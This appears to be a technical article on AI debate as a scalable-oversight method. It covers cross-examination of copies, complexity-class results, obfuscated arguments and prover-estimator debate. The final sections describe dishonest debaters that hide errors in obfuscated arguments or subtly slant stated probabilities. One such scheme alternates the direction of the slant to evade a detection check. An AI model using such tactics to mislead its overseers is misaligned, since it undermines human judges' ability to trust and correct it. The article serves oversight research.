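### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues explain the idea with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to fixed rules. Its state consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's internal setting. In their example, the machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and the dishonest debater makes a false claim about its final state.

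If the states were short, debate could settle the matter without copies. The debaters would keep halving the disputed part of the computation, as Alice and Bob did with the range of primes, and n halvings would reduce 2ⁿ steps to one. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need only 100 rounds, so its length isn't the obstacle.

The obstacle is the size of the states. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can fill about 2¹⁰⁰ tape cells, and if each cell holds a 0 or a 1, the tape has 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents. A dishonest debater with 1,000 bits to describe the halfway state can choose among only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions. A typical description must therefore fit an enormous number of states, some of which may follow from the starting state while others lead to the false result.

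Suppose, for example, that a machine starts with 1 and doubles its number eight times, so it should end with 256. The dishonest debater claims that it ends with 272 and says that the number after four steps is "in the teens". That description fits both 16, which is the correct number after four doublings, and 17, which four more doublings would turn into 272. The dishonest debater can then say that it meant 16 if the honest debater attacks the first four steps, or 17 if the honest debater attacks the last four.

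The numbers 16 and 17 differ in only one bit, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The honest debater can ask a copy whether the number after four steps is odd. Suppose that the copies say it is, and that their most common answers to other questions give the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 34, 68, 136, 272. The honest debater can now find the error:

| Stretch in dispute | Number the copies give halfway | Half with the error |
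|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 8, from 1 to 272 | 17 at step 4 | First, because 1 doubled four times is 16 |
| Steps 0 to 4, from 1 to 17 | 4 at step 2 | Second, because 4 doubled twice is 16 |
| Steps 2 to 4, from 4 to 17 | 8 at step 3 | Second, because 8 doubled is 16 |
| Steps 3 to 4, from 8 to 17 | None | The judge checks this step |

A judge could read these numbers, but the same method works when the states are too large to write down. The honest debater again treats the copies' most common answer about each bit as a commitment, and together these answers define a complete state for every step. If the copies misstate the start or contradict the claimed ending, the honest debater can show that immediately. Otherwise, the first state is correct and the last is false, so at least one state doesn't follow from the one before it.

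Once halving has left a single step, the honest debater names a cell that changes wrongly in that step. A cell's new contents depend only on the previous contents of that cell and its neighbours, and on what the head was doing there, so the judge needs to read only a few bits. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits its copies would give, the judge can see that the step breaks the machine's rules. If it changes one of them, ten questions to copies from the start of the debate will expose the contradiction at least 99.9% of the time.

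A question about one bit is short even when the state is huge. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number and the cell number have at most 31 digits each, so the question fits within the 200-character limit in the 2020 rules.

Barnes and colleagues work through only the case in which the copies give one value of each bit more than half the time. If every copy answers, the only other possibility for a bit is an even split, since it has only two values. The honest debater can then treat either value as the commitment. If a copy refuses to answer, the rules of a formal model can count the refusal as a 0.

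The example so far covers EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP lies between PSPACE and NEXP. To reach NEXP, the machine must also check an exponentially long proof that a debater claims to have. The honest debater can ask copies for bits of the proof, just as it asks for bits of a state.

These results depend heavily on two idealizations. The honest debater has to know how the copies would answer questions about an exponential number of bits, which is the most demanding form of the shared-knowledge assumption. The questions also have to be perfectly clear, like "What is in cell 40 at step 12?" A question about displacement may itself need clarifying.

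### How firm the NEXP result is

Barnes and colleagues link to a separate document on the complexity of team games without secrets for the full proof. A commenter found it hard to parse and asked for a statement of the theorem in standard complexity-theory terms. Later work repeats the result without proving it again. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) lists safety proposals by complexity class, with debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP. Hubinger proves several other entries himself but links to an existing proof for this one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the OpenAI write-up for the result. These citations all rely on the same informal proof, so they aren't independent checks.

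An older theorem about interactive proofs gives better support. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a verifier of the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that these multi-prover proofs cover exactly the problems in NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP. Separating the provers therefore extends interactive proofs from PSPACE to NEXP, the same step that Barnes and colleagues claim for debate.

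The mechanism is also much the same. Suppose the verifier asks one prover for three entries in a huge table, then picks one of the three at random and asks another prover for it. The second prover hears only that one question, so its answer can't depend on the other two. Its answers to all the possible questions therefore form a fixed table. If any of the first prover's three answers differs from that table, the verifier has at least a one in three chance of catching it. If the verifier repeats this 20 times with fresh provers, a first prover that departs from the table every time has less than a one in 2,000 chance of escaping. In a debate, the live debater is like the first prover and a copy from an earlier round is like the second.

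But multi-prover proofs have no opponent to point out errors. A false colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ points might contain a single clash, which random checks would almost never find. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this by having honest provers encode their proof algebraically, so that any false proof contains many errors. Debate doesn't need the encoding if the honest debater can point to the clash. But random checks have the advantage that nobody has to know the table in advance.

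This gives a second way to reach NEXP. If the judge can choose questions at random and put them to separate copies of a debater, those copies can act as the provers, so debate with copies reaches at least NEXP by the theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund. This argument doesn't need shared knowledge. The claim about the complexity class is therefore more secure than it would be with the informal proof alone.

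The second route is less useful for the questions debate is supposed to answer, because many of them depend on human judgement. Complexity theorists model a person's judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that central theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's, fail once a computation can consult an oracle. The algebraic encoding requires knowing how the computation works internally, and a person's judgement has no formula to encode. An opponent who points to one step avoids this problem, because the judge can ask a person about that step directly.

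### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters can't search through 2¹⁰⁰ states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with realistic limits. The honest debater has to win using polynomial computing time, even if its opponent has unlimited time. The judge does much less work than either debater and rarely consults a person. One aim listed in their slides is that honesty should take about as much computing as solving the problem directly.

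These limits rule out NEXP. The honest debater must be able to carry out the computation itself, or at least check a proposed solution when it has one, and a person must in principle be able to verify every step. Three of the theorems show how the required resources grow. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to changes in human judgement. The table leaves out constant factors.

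| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation, without cross-examination (Theorem 5.1) | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination, people always judge a question the same way (Theorem 5.3) | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination, people's judgements vary (Theorem 6.2) | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

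Without cross-examination, the judge has to read a full state in each round, so its work grows with the memory the computation uses. Cross-examination removes that dependence on memory in Theorem 5.3. Large states also limited ordinary debate to PSPACE, so this is the same gain on a smaller scale.

Definition 5.2 allows both questioning separate copies and reading the transcript selectively, but the proof of Theorem 5.3 obtains this gain with selective reading alone. One debater writes out every step of the computation. The other names a step that is wrong, and the judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. If the result is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest debater can find it by running the computation once.

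Writing out the computation binds the first debater just as copies would, because every entry is already written when the second debater chooses where to attack. This is practical for a million steps but not for 2¹⁰⁰. For a computation that long, only copies can hold the first debater to entries that nobody has written down.

Theorem 5.3 requires people to give the same answer whenever they face the same question. It also requires the honest debater to predict that answer perfectly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be more than AI systems can do. Theorem 6.2 allows people's judgements to vary. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. One debater works through the plan and might estimate a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study.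 If the other debater disputes this estimate, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

If nobody disputes the estimate, the debate has to continue as if a person had given an answer. The protocol makes a random choice with a 75% chance of "flawed", and neither debater should be able to influence it. This is where the copies come in:

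1. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 through a copy that can't see the other number.
2. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If they are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than 0.75, the study counts as flawed.

If either number is truly random, so is the result, whatever number the other debater chooses without seeing it. But a debater who had seen the 0.62 could answer 0.20, making the result 0.82 and keeping the study in the analysis.

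This proof uses copies to keep each debater from reacting to the other's number. Nobody asks the copies what a statement meant or checks their answers for contradictions. A trusted source of random numbers would work just as well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one in their computer-checked version of the proof. Theorems 5.3 and 6.2 are therefore weak evidence that questioning copies about ambiguous terms works, even though both are labelled "cross-examination".

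Under Theorem 6.2, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. It can't be certain of winning, because the computation involves chance and may give the right answer only two thirds of the time. Holding 101 debates and taking the majority result would reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to about 2%.

The theorem is useful only if no single type of judgement has too much influence. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K points. At worst, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the protocol then saves the judge no work. Even with a moderate K of 10, settling one dispute could take about two billion human judgements, given the constants in the published protocol. The theorem shows that the number of judgements needn't grow with the length of the computation, but it doesn't establish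 how many a real debate would need.

### Checking one step of a written computation

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that is always enough for a judge to read. It considers problems that a circuit can compute, where each gate takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its two inputs and Alice's output for it.

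The judge reads at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 to check it, or 23 in total. Alice has to write about a million bits, but the total counts only the bits the judge reads.

The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If a circuit can carry out the judge's procedure, Alice can write out that procedure and Bob can point to an error in it. This leads to the paper's main theorem, that the number of bits a problem needs is at most proportional to log n exactly when the problem belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the input.

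For a million-bit input, any problem whose answer depends on every bit needs at least about 20 queries. The paper's upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that decides the debate. If n is the number of input bits, the limit is about 43 queries for a circuit with n² gates and about 63 for one with n³. The paper's conclusion is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that around 20 queries would be enough however complex the problem, though even 63 is tiny compared with a million.

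The paper calls this procedure "cross-examination", although nobody questions a separate copy of a debater. Both debaters can see everything written so far, so the method stays within PSPACE/poly even though the debaters have unlimited computing power. The NEXP result requires answers from copies that don't know what else the debate has covered.

| Result | What stops a debater from changing its answer | Conditions |
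|---|---|---|
| NEXP, as argued by Barnes and colleagues | Copies that haven't seen the later debate | Both debaters have unlimited computing power and know everything the other knows. The questions are unambiguous. |
| Theorem 5.3 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A written record of every step | The honest debater can run the computation and predict human judgements, which never vary. |
| Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A written record, with copies used only to supply random numbers | Human judgements may vary, but the result must not be too sensitive to them. The honest debater can estimate their probabilities. |
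| The limit of log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits in *Debate is efficient with your time* | A written record of every gate | Both debaters have unlimited computing power, and everyone knows the circuit. |

All four results concern the strategies available to the debaters, and none shows that training would find the honest one. The UK's AI Security Institute treats that question as a subject for further research, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when methods like debate have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be.

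The iceberg debate is closer to the NEXP argument than to the results that rely on a written record. A debater could write out a million logic gates, but it couldn't list in advance everything it might mean by "displacement". Barnes therefore gave up on such lists and used copies instead.

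## Errors that cross-examination does not find

The NEXP argument assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, so it can always find the false step once the copies' answers are fixed. A real debater may be unable to find it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains an error somewhere. Every term in such an argument can be clearly defined, and every copy can give the same answers.

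### A false step that neither debater can locate

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning it is the product of smaller whole numbers, but nobody has published its factors. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, two debaters argue about whether it has any.

The honest debater says that it does, because a test T identifies it as composite, and gives a proof that T works:

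(1) Lemma L is true.
(2) L implies that T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater says that it has no factors:

(1) It has no prime factor smaller than X.
(2) It has no prime factor between X and the number's square root.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the missing factor is equally likely to be in either range. (The square root is an addition to the original example. RSA-2048 also has a prime factor above its square root, so without an upper limit the honest debater would know that (2) was false.)

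The honest debater knows that one of these claims is wrong, but not which one. If it could keep halving the set of claims and always pick the half that contains the wrong one, about a thousand choices would lead it to a factor. Choosing the right objection every time is therefore as hard as factoring the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but it can't tell which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be correct, and so does almost every step in the dishonest one.

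Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof. They were more worried about physics, where the two kinds of argument looked alike. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg problem. At the early branches, nothing showed which half contained the mistake. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

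Their general method is to choose a subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the main claim is false, and then argue that the subclaim is true and implies the main claim. Formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. Suppose F is false, and write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater picks statements A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true, and argues for F like this:

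- (1) A
  - (1.1) B ⇒ A
  - (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2) A ⇒ F
  - (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
  - (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of the four statements at the bottom, the leaves of the tree, is false:

| Is A true? | Are B and C true? | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | (2.1) |
| Yes | C is false | (2.2) |
| No | B is true | (1.1) |
| No | B is false | (1.2) |

In the first row, A is true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. C is true, so (2.1) is also false. But (2.2) is true because it starts from a false statement, and (1.1) and (1.2) are true because A is true.

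If neither debater knows anything about A, B and C, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can split every leaf again in the same way, so a tree with d levels has 2ᵈ leaves and only one is false. At d = 10 there are 1,024 leaves, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. The judge would have to check 922 for a 90% chance.

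### Why another question to a copy doesn't help

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater knows which step fails under each definition and only needs to learn which definition its opponent is using. In the logic tree, the honest debater knows what every statement means but not which ones are true, and the copies can't tell it because they don't know either.

| Question to a copy | Likely answer | Why the honest debater still can't choose an objection |
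|---|---|---|
| What does B mean? | The same clear definition every time | The definition doesn't show whether B is true |
| Is (1.1) true? | Yes | The opponent has already claimed this |
| Are all four leaves true? | Yes | One answer must be wrong, but the honest debater already knew that |
| Which leaf is false? | None | The copy doesn't know of a false one |
| How likely is A? | Almost certain | An honest debater would say the same about its own subclaims |

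Questioning ten copies of the opponent produces the same answers ten times. The opponent is fully committed to a false argument, but the honest debater can't say which commitment to attack.

Barnes and Christiano let the honest debater say how the truth of one claim depends on another. If it gave A and A ⇒ F a 50% chance each, the judge might think there was a 25% chance that both were true. Under their rules, it can instead give A a 50% chance and A ⇒ F no chance if A is true. These probabilities describe the first split correctly, but the debate follows only one branch, and the disagreement gets smaller at every level. After ten levels, the dishonest debater says that a leaf is certainly true and the honest one says that it is 99.9% likely.

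A judge can't reliably settle a disagreement of only a few percentage points. In two partly expanded honest arguments about physics, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater can verify. They draw an analogy with complexity theory, where debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the class MA.

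MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, sends Arthur a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may use random choices, so he has a small chance of making a mistake. For example, the proof could be a valid colouring of a network with a thousand points. A colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ points is too long to send, and cross-examination was supposed to make claims about colourings of that size checkable.

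*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a related theorem for a model of debate in which the prover holds evidence that its opponent doesn't. If the honest opponent can do its part efficiently, an exchange between one prover and the judge can replace the debate with the same guarantees. This exchange can take many messages, so it isn't limited to MA, but the theorem supports the view that an opponent with limited computing power adds less than the early theory suggested.

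The limit matters because experts often know things that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may know which approach tends to work. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to build a much longer argument out of simpler ideas, and the experience that led to the right answer may not help find a mistake in that argument. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in writing to that standard.

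Researchers saw two cases in which a judge could still trust a long argument. The argument may be short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

A commenter suggested a simpler way to make debaters commit themselves. Each would write a detailed argument in language the judge could understand, then read the other's. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the opponent's text. If the honest debater pointed to a contradiction or an unsupported statement, the dishonest one would have to quote the sentences that supported the disputed claim.

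A written argument, like a written-out computation, binds the debater who wrote it as copies of that debater would. It is easier to use than copies because the honest debater doesn't have to predict what a copy will say or deal with accidental disagreements between copies. But it can still contain ambiguous phrases whose meaning the debaters might need cross-examination to settle.

Barnes replied that the method works and is close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it only works for arguments short enough to write down, which again means MA. At 250 characters per leaf, the tree with 1,024 leaves would take 256,000 characters, about the length of a short book. A tree with 30 levels would have more than a billion leaves. Barnes and Christiano also note that anyone able to check every step doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their proofs, and a model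 trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws.

### Estimating where the error might be

The main attempt to get past this limit stops asking the honest debater to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. A debate goes like this:

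1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains if Bob's first estimate was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
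5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where Bob has to defend his estimate of it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the protocol compares that judgement with Bob's estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so if Alice has told the truth throughout, catching Bob late in the debate makes up for any earlier losses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

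Bob can win against the logic tree without knowing which leaf is false. He says that F has no chance of being true, then gives (1) and (2) a 50% chance each and adds that exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing. Whichever branch she picks, Bob can continue in the same way until he gives the last leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. If she had admitted at the start that F was false, she would have earned the small reward for agreeing with Bob.

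The protocol still uses a form of cross-examination in its last round. Alice must give the relevant piece of evidence with the rest of the debate removed from her context, so her answers about different pieces have to belong to a single proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power and whose estimates she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof constructs Bob with a learning algorithm that nobody could run, because it requires the correct answers. Training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computing power includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so the method is meant for a few subclaims at a time.

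### Stable and fragile arguments

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A low ρ means that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the main claim.

A vote among 99 research papers shows how much ρ can vary. If 66 papers support a claim and a majority is enough, then 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn it. Someone who chose those 17 at random would change any given supporting paper about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 50.

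| Alice's claim about 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | 17 | About 4 | About 1,000 |
| 50 support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | About 310 million |
| All 99 support the conclusion, and all of them must | 1 | 99 | About 9.5 billion |

The last column shows roughly how the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows if each debate has five levels. In the last row, ρ⁵ equals the number of leaves in the whole tree, so the method is no more efficient than random checks. The same is true of the logic tree, where each step has two subclaims that must both be true. Its ρ is 2, so ten levels give 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

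Bob can defeat a dishonest argument whether or not it is stable, but he can also defeat an honest argument that is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, and accept that their protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when they are unstable. Barnes and Christiano had posed the same problem in 2020. A judge could avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long argument that depends on all its steps, but this would also reject honest ones.

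No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. An argument based on many independent studies is often stable, but a mathematical proof can fail because of one bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This wouldn't help with a long chain of physical reasoning that is too informal for Lean and too unstable for prover-estimator debate.

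An honest Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim in her argument, so splitting a question into enough independent pieces of evidence isn't sufficient. The result holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

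### The follow-up work of 2026

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify Bob's job and strengthen the guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either choose a subclaim to debate further or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers support her conclusion. If at most half do, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as support, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round, or 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, he would need about 4,700 debates for a 99% chance of catching her.

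Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training would have to readjust Bob for each new version of Alice. But the new protocol covers the same class of problems, and an honest debater with a fragile argument still loses.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such protocol needs a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ to find the false subclaim. Adding questions to copies wouldn't remove this limit, because their answers give no new information about how people would judge the leaves. A better protocol would have to use some known structure in human judgement.

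Other recent proposals replace the opponent but also need robust evidence. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover and needs more human judgements as the evidence becomes less robust. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) restores the prover to an earlier state before every query, which is close to questioning a copy. Its experiments used 50 images, selected because the answer for each depended on a fairly robust majority of small partial views. The paper points out that a judge could have estimated these majorities without a prover by looking at about as many views as the protocol required.

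### True statements that mislead together

An argument can also fail when the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong with it. In the debate about whether free entry would close a museum, suppose the dishonest debater says:

(1) Ticket sales bring in 40% of the museum's income.
(2) A museum in the next town closed a year after it stopped charging.

Both statements are true, but the other museum closed because its roof collapsed. If the honest debater attacks (1) or (2), it loses. Questions about definitions don't help either, because every term is clear and the copies can truthfully confirm both statements.

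Barnes and Christiano's meta-debate question is meant for arguments like this. The honest debater can use it to argue that (2) is irrelevant because of the roof, and the dishonest debater must then dispute either what happened to the roof or why it matters.

Cross-examination can help prepare this objection. The honest debater could ask a copy of the opponent whether free entry caused the other museum to close. If the copy says yes, the opponent is committed to a false claim. If it says no, the honest debater can show the judge that answer in the meta-debate. But this works only if the misleading suggestion can be put in a short question. If the suggestion comes from how the opponent chose twenty true examples over a whole debate, there may be no single claim for the opponent to accept or deny.

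A false position can stay consistent under extensive questioning. One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's work argued that wrong beliefs usually come in sets, where some beliefs explain away the contradictions that others would cause. People with opposing worldviews can therefore question each other at length without agreeing on whether a given step is valid. Cross-examination can establish what a debater with such a set of beliefs thinks, but a judge who rules only on contradictions would have no contradiction to rule on.

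### When the question has no settled meaning

Two debaters can disagree without either being wrong, because they are answering different questions. Suppose the question is whether the museum can afford free entry. One debater takes "afford" to mean that the museum would break even without help, and the other takes it to mean that the city would cover any loss. Both define the word clearly, each debater's copies give the same definition it does, and both arguments are sound, so cross-examination finds no error.

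Cross-examination can show that the debaters use "afford" differently, but not which meaning the judge should adopt. In the physics trials, the question-definer dealt with this. In ordinary use, the person who asked the question would have to decide, and Barnes and Christiano expected that some ambiguity could remain even after a long explanation of the question.

### A correct verdict from slanted evidence

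A debater can also give the right answer while using the debate to influence what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater might prove that it is, but choose evidence that subtly suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct, but no one in the debate examines the suggestion.

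The paper models this by giving a debater two goals, winning the debate and revealing a hidden fact that the judge doesn't need. A strategy is admissible if the debater still wins often enough. The paper then measures, in bits, how much the part of the debate available to the judge reveals about the hidden fact. This shows how much the judge could learn, but not whether a person would notice the signal or be misled by it.

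The model uses the doubly-efficient protocol for variable human judgements, so it doesn't cover questions about definitions. To slant the debate, the debater shifts each probability it states by a small amount Δ, up if the hidden fact is true and down if it is false.

Suppose the computation has a sensitivity of 1. The debater can then shift each probability by almost 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, with little effect on its chance of winning. If an honest debater would win two thirds of the time, a debater that shifts its probabilities this way wins between 65% and 68% of the time. A larger shift reveals the hidden fact sooner, but the opponent is more likely to notice that a probability is wrong and dispute it.

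The amount revealed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the judge could work out almost everything about it. When the shift Δ is 1/2,400, this takes millions of rounds. If every correct probability was about 50%, someone who knew those probabilities could count the bits after 5.8 million rounds and tell which way the debater had slanted the bits about 98% of the time. Doubling the shift would cut the number of rounds needed to a quarter.

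Disputing a figure can also reveal the hidden fact immediately, because the judge then sees the figure. If a debater estimates a probability from 100 samples, an honest figure is a whole number of percentage points. A figure of 50.3% would therefore show that the debater had added 0.3 points, and 49.7% would show that it had subtracted them.

The sliding-window check in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a constant shift remains in the average. With W = 256, the check can detect a shift sixteen times smaller than 1/150, which is enough to catch the 1/2,400 shift. A debater using that shift would then win at most 1 in 150 debates, while an honest debater with a true claim would still win at least 60%.

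The check requires the judge to test every round in the window, which takes more than ten billion samples for 256 rounds. A debater can also use a smaller shift and take longer to reveal the fact. Making the debater take four times as many rounds requires a window four times as long.

A debater could avoid the check by alternating the direction of its slant. If the hidden fact is true, the debater could raise its probabilities in odd rounds and lower them in even rounds, and do the reverse if the fact is false. The average error would stay close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still work out whether the fact is true. The paper's guarantee covers only a slant that keeps the same direction.

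Even a debater that reports every probability correctly can reveal something through its choice of answer. In another of the paper's examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry. One half of the list has 300 marked entries and the other has 100, and the hidden fact is which half has more. The program picks entries at random until it finds a marked one, so its answer is always correct, but it comes from the half with more 75% of the time. A debater choosing between true examples could deliberately favour one side without making any false statement for its opponent to attack.

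The opponent also has little reason to object to a slant that doesn't affect the verdict. In the bridge debate, it might know that the evidence gives too much weight to poor maintenance. It could question a copy and get a clear admission that other causes were possible. But the bridge would still be unsafe, so the opponent would gain nothing by showing that admission to the judge.
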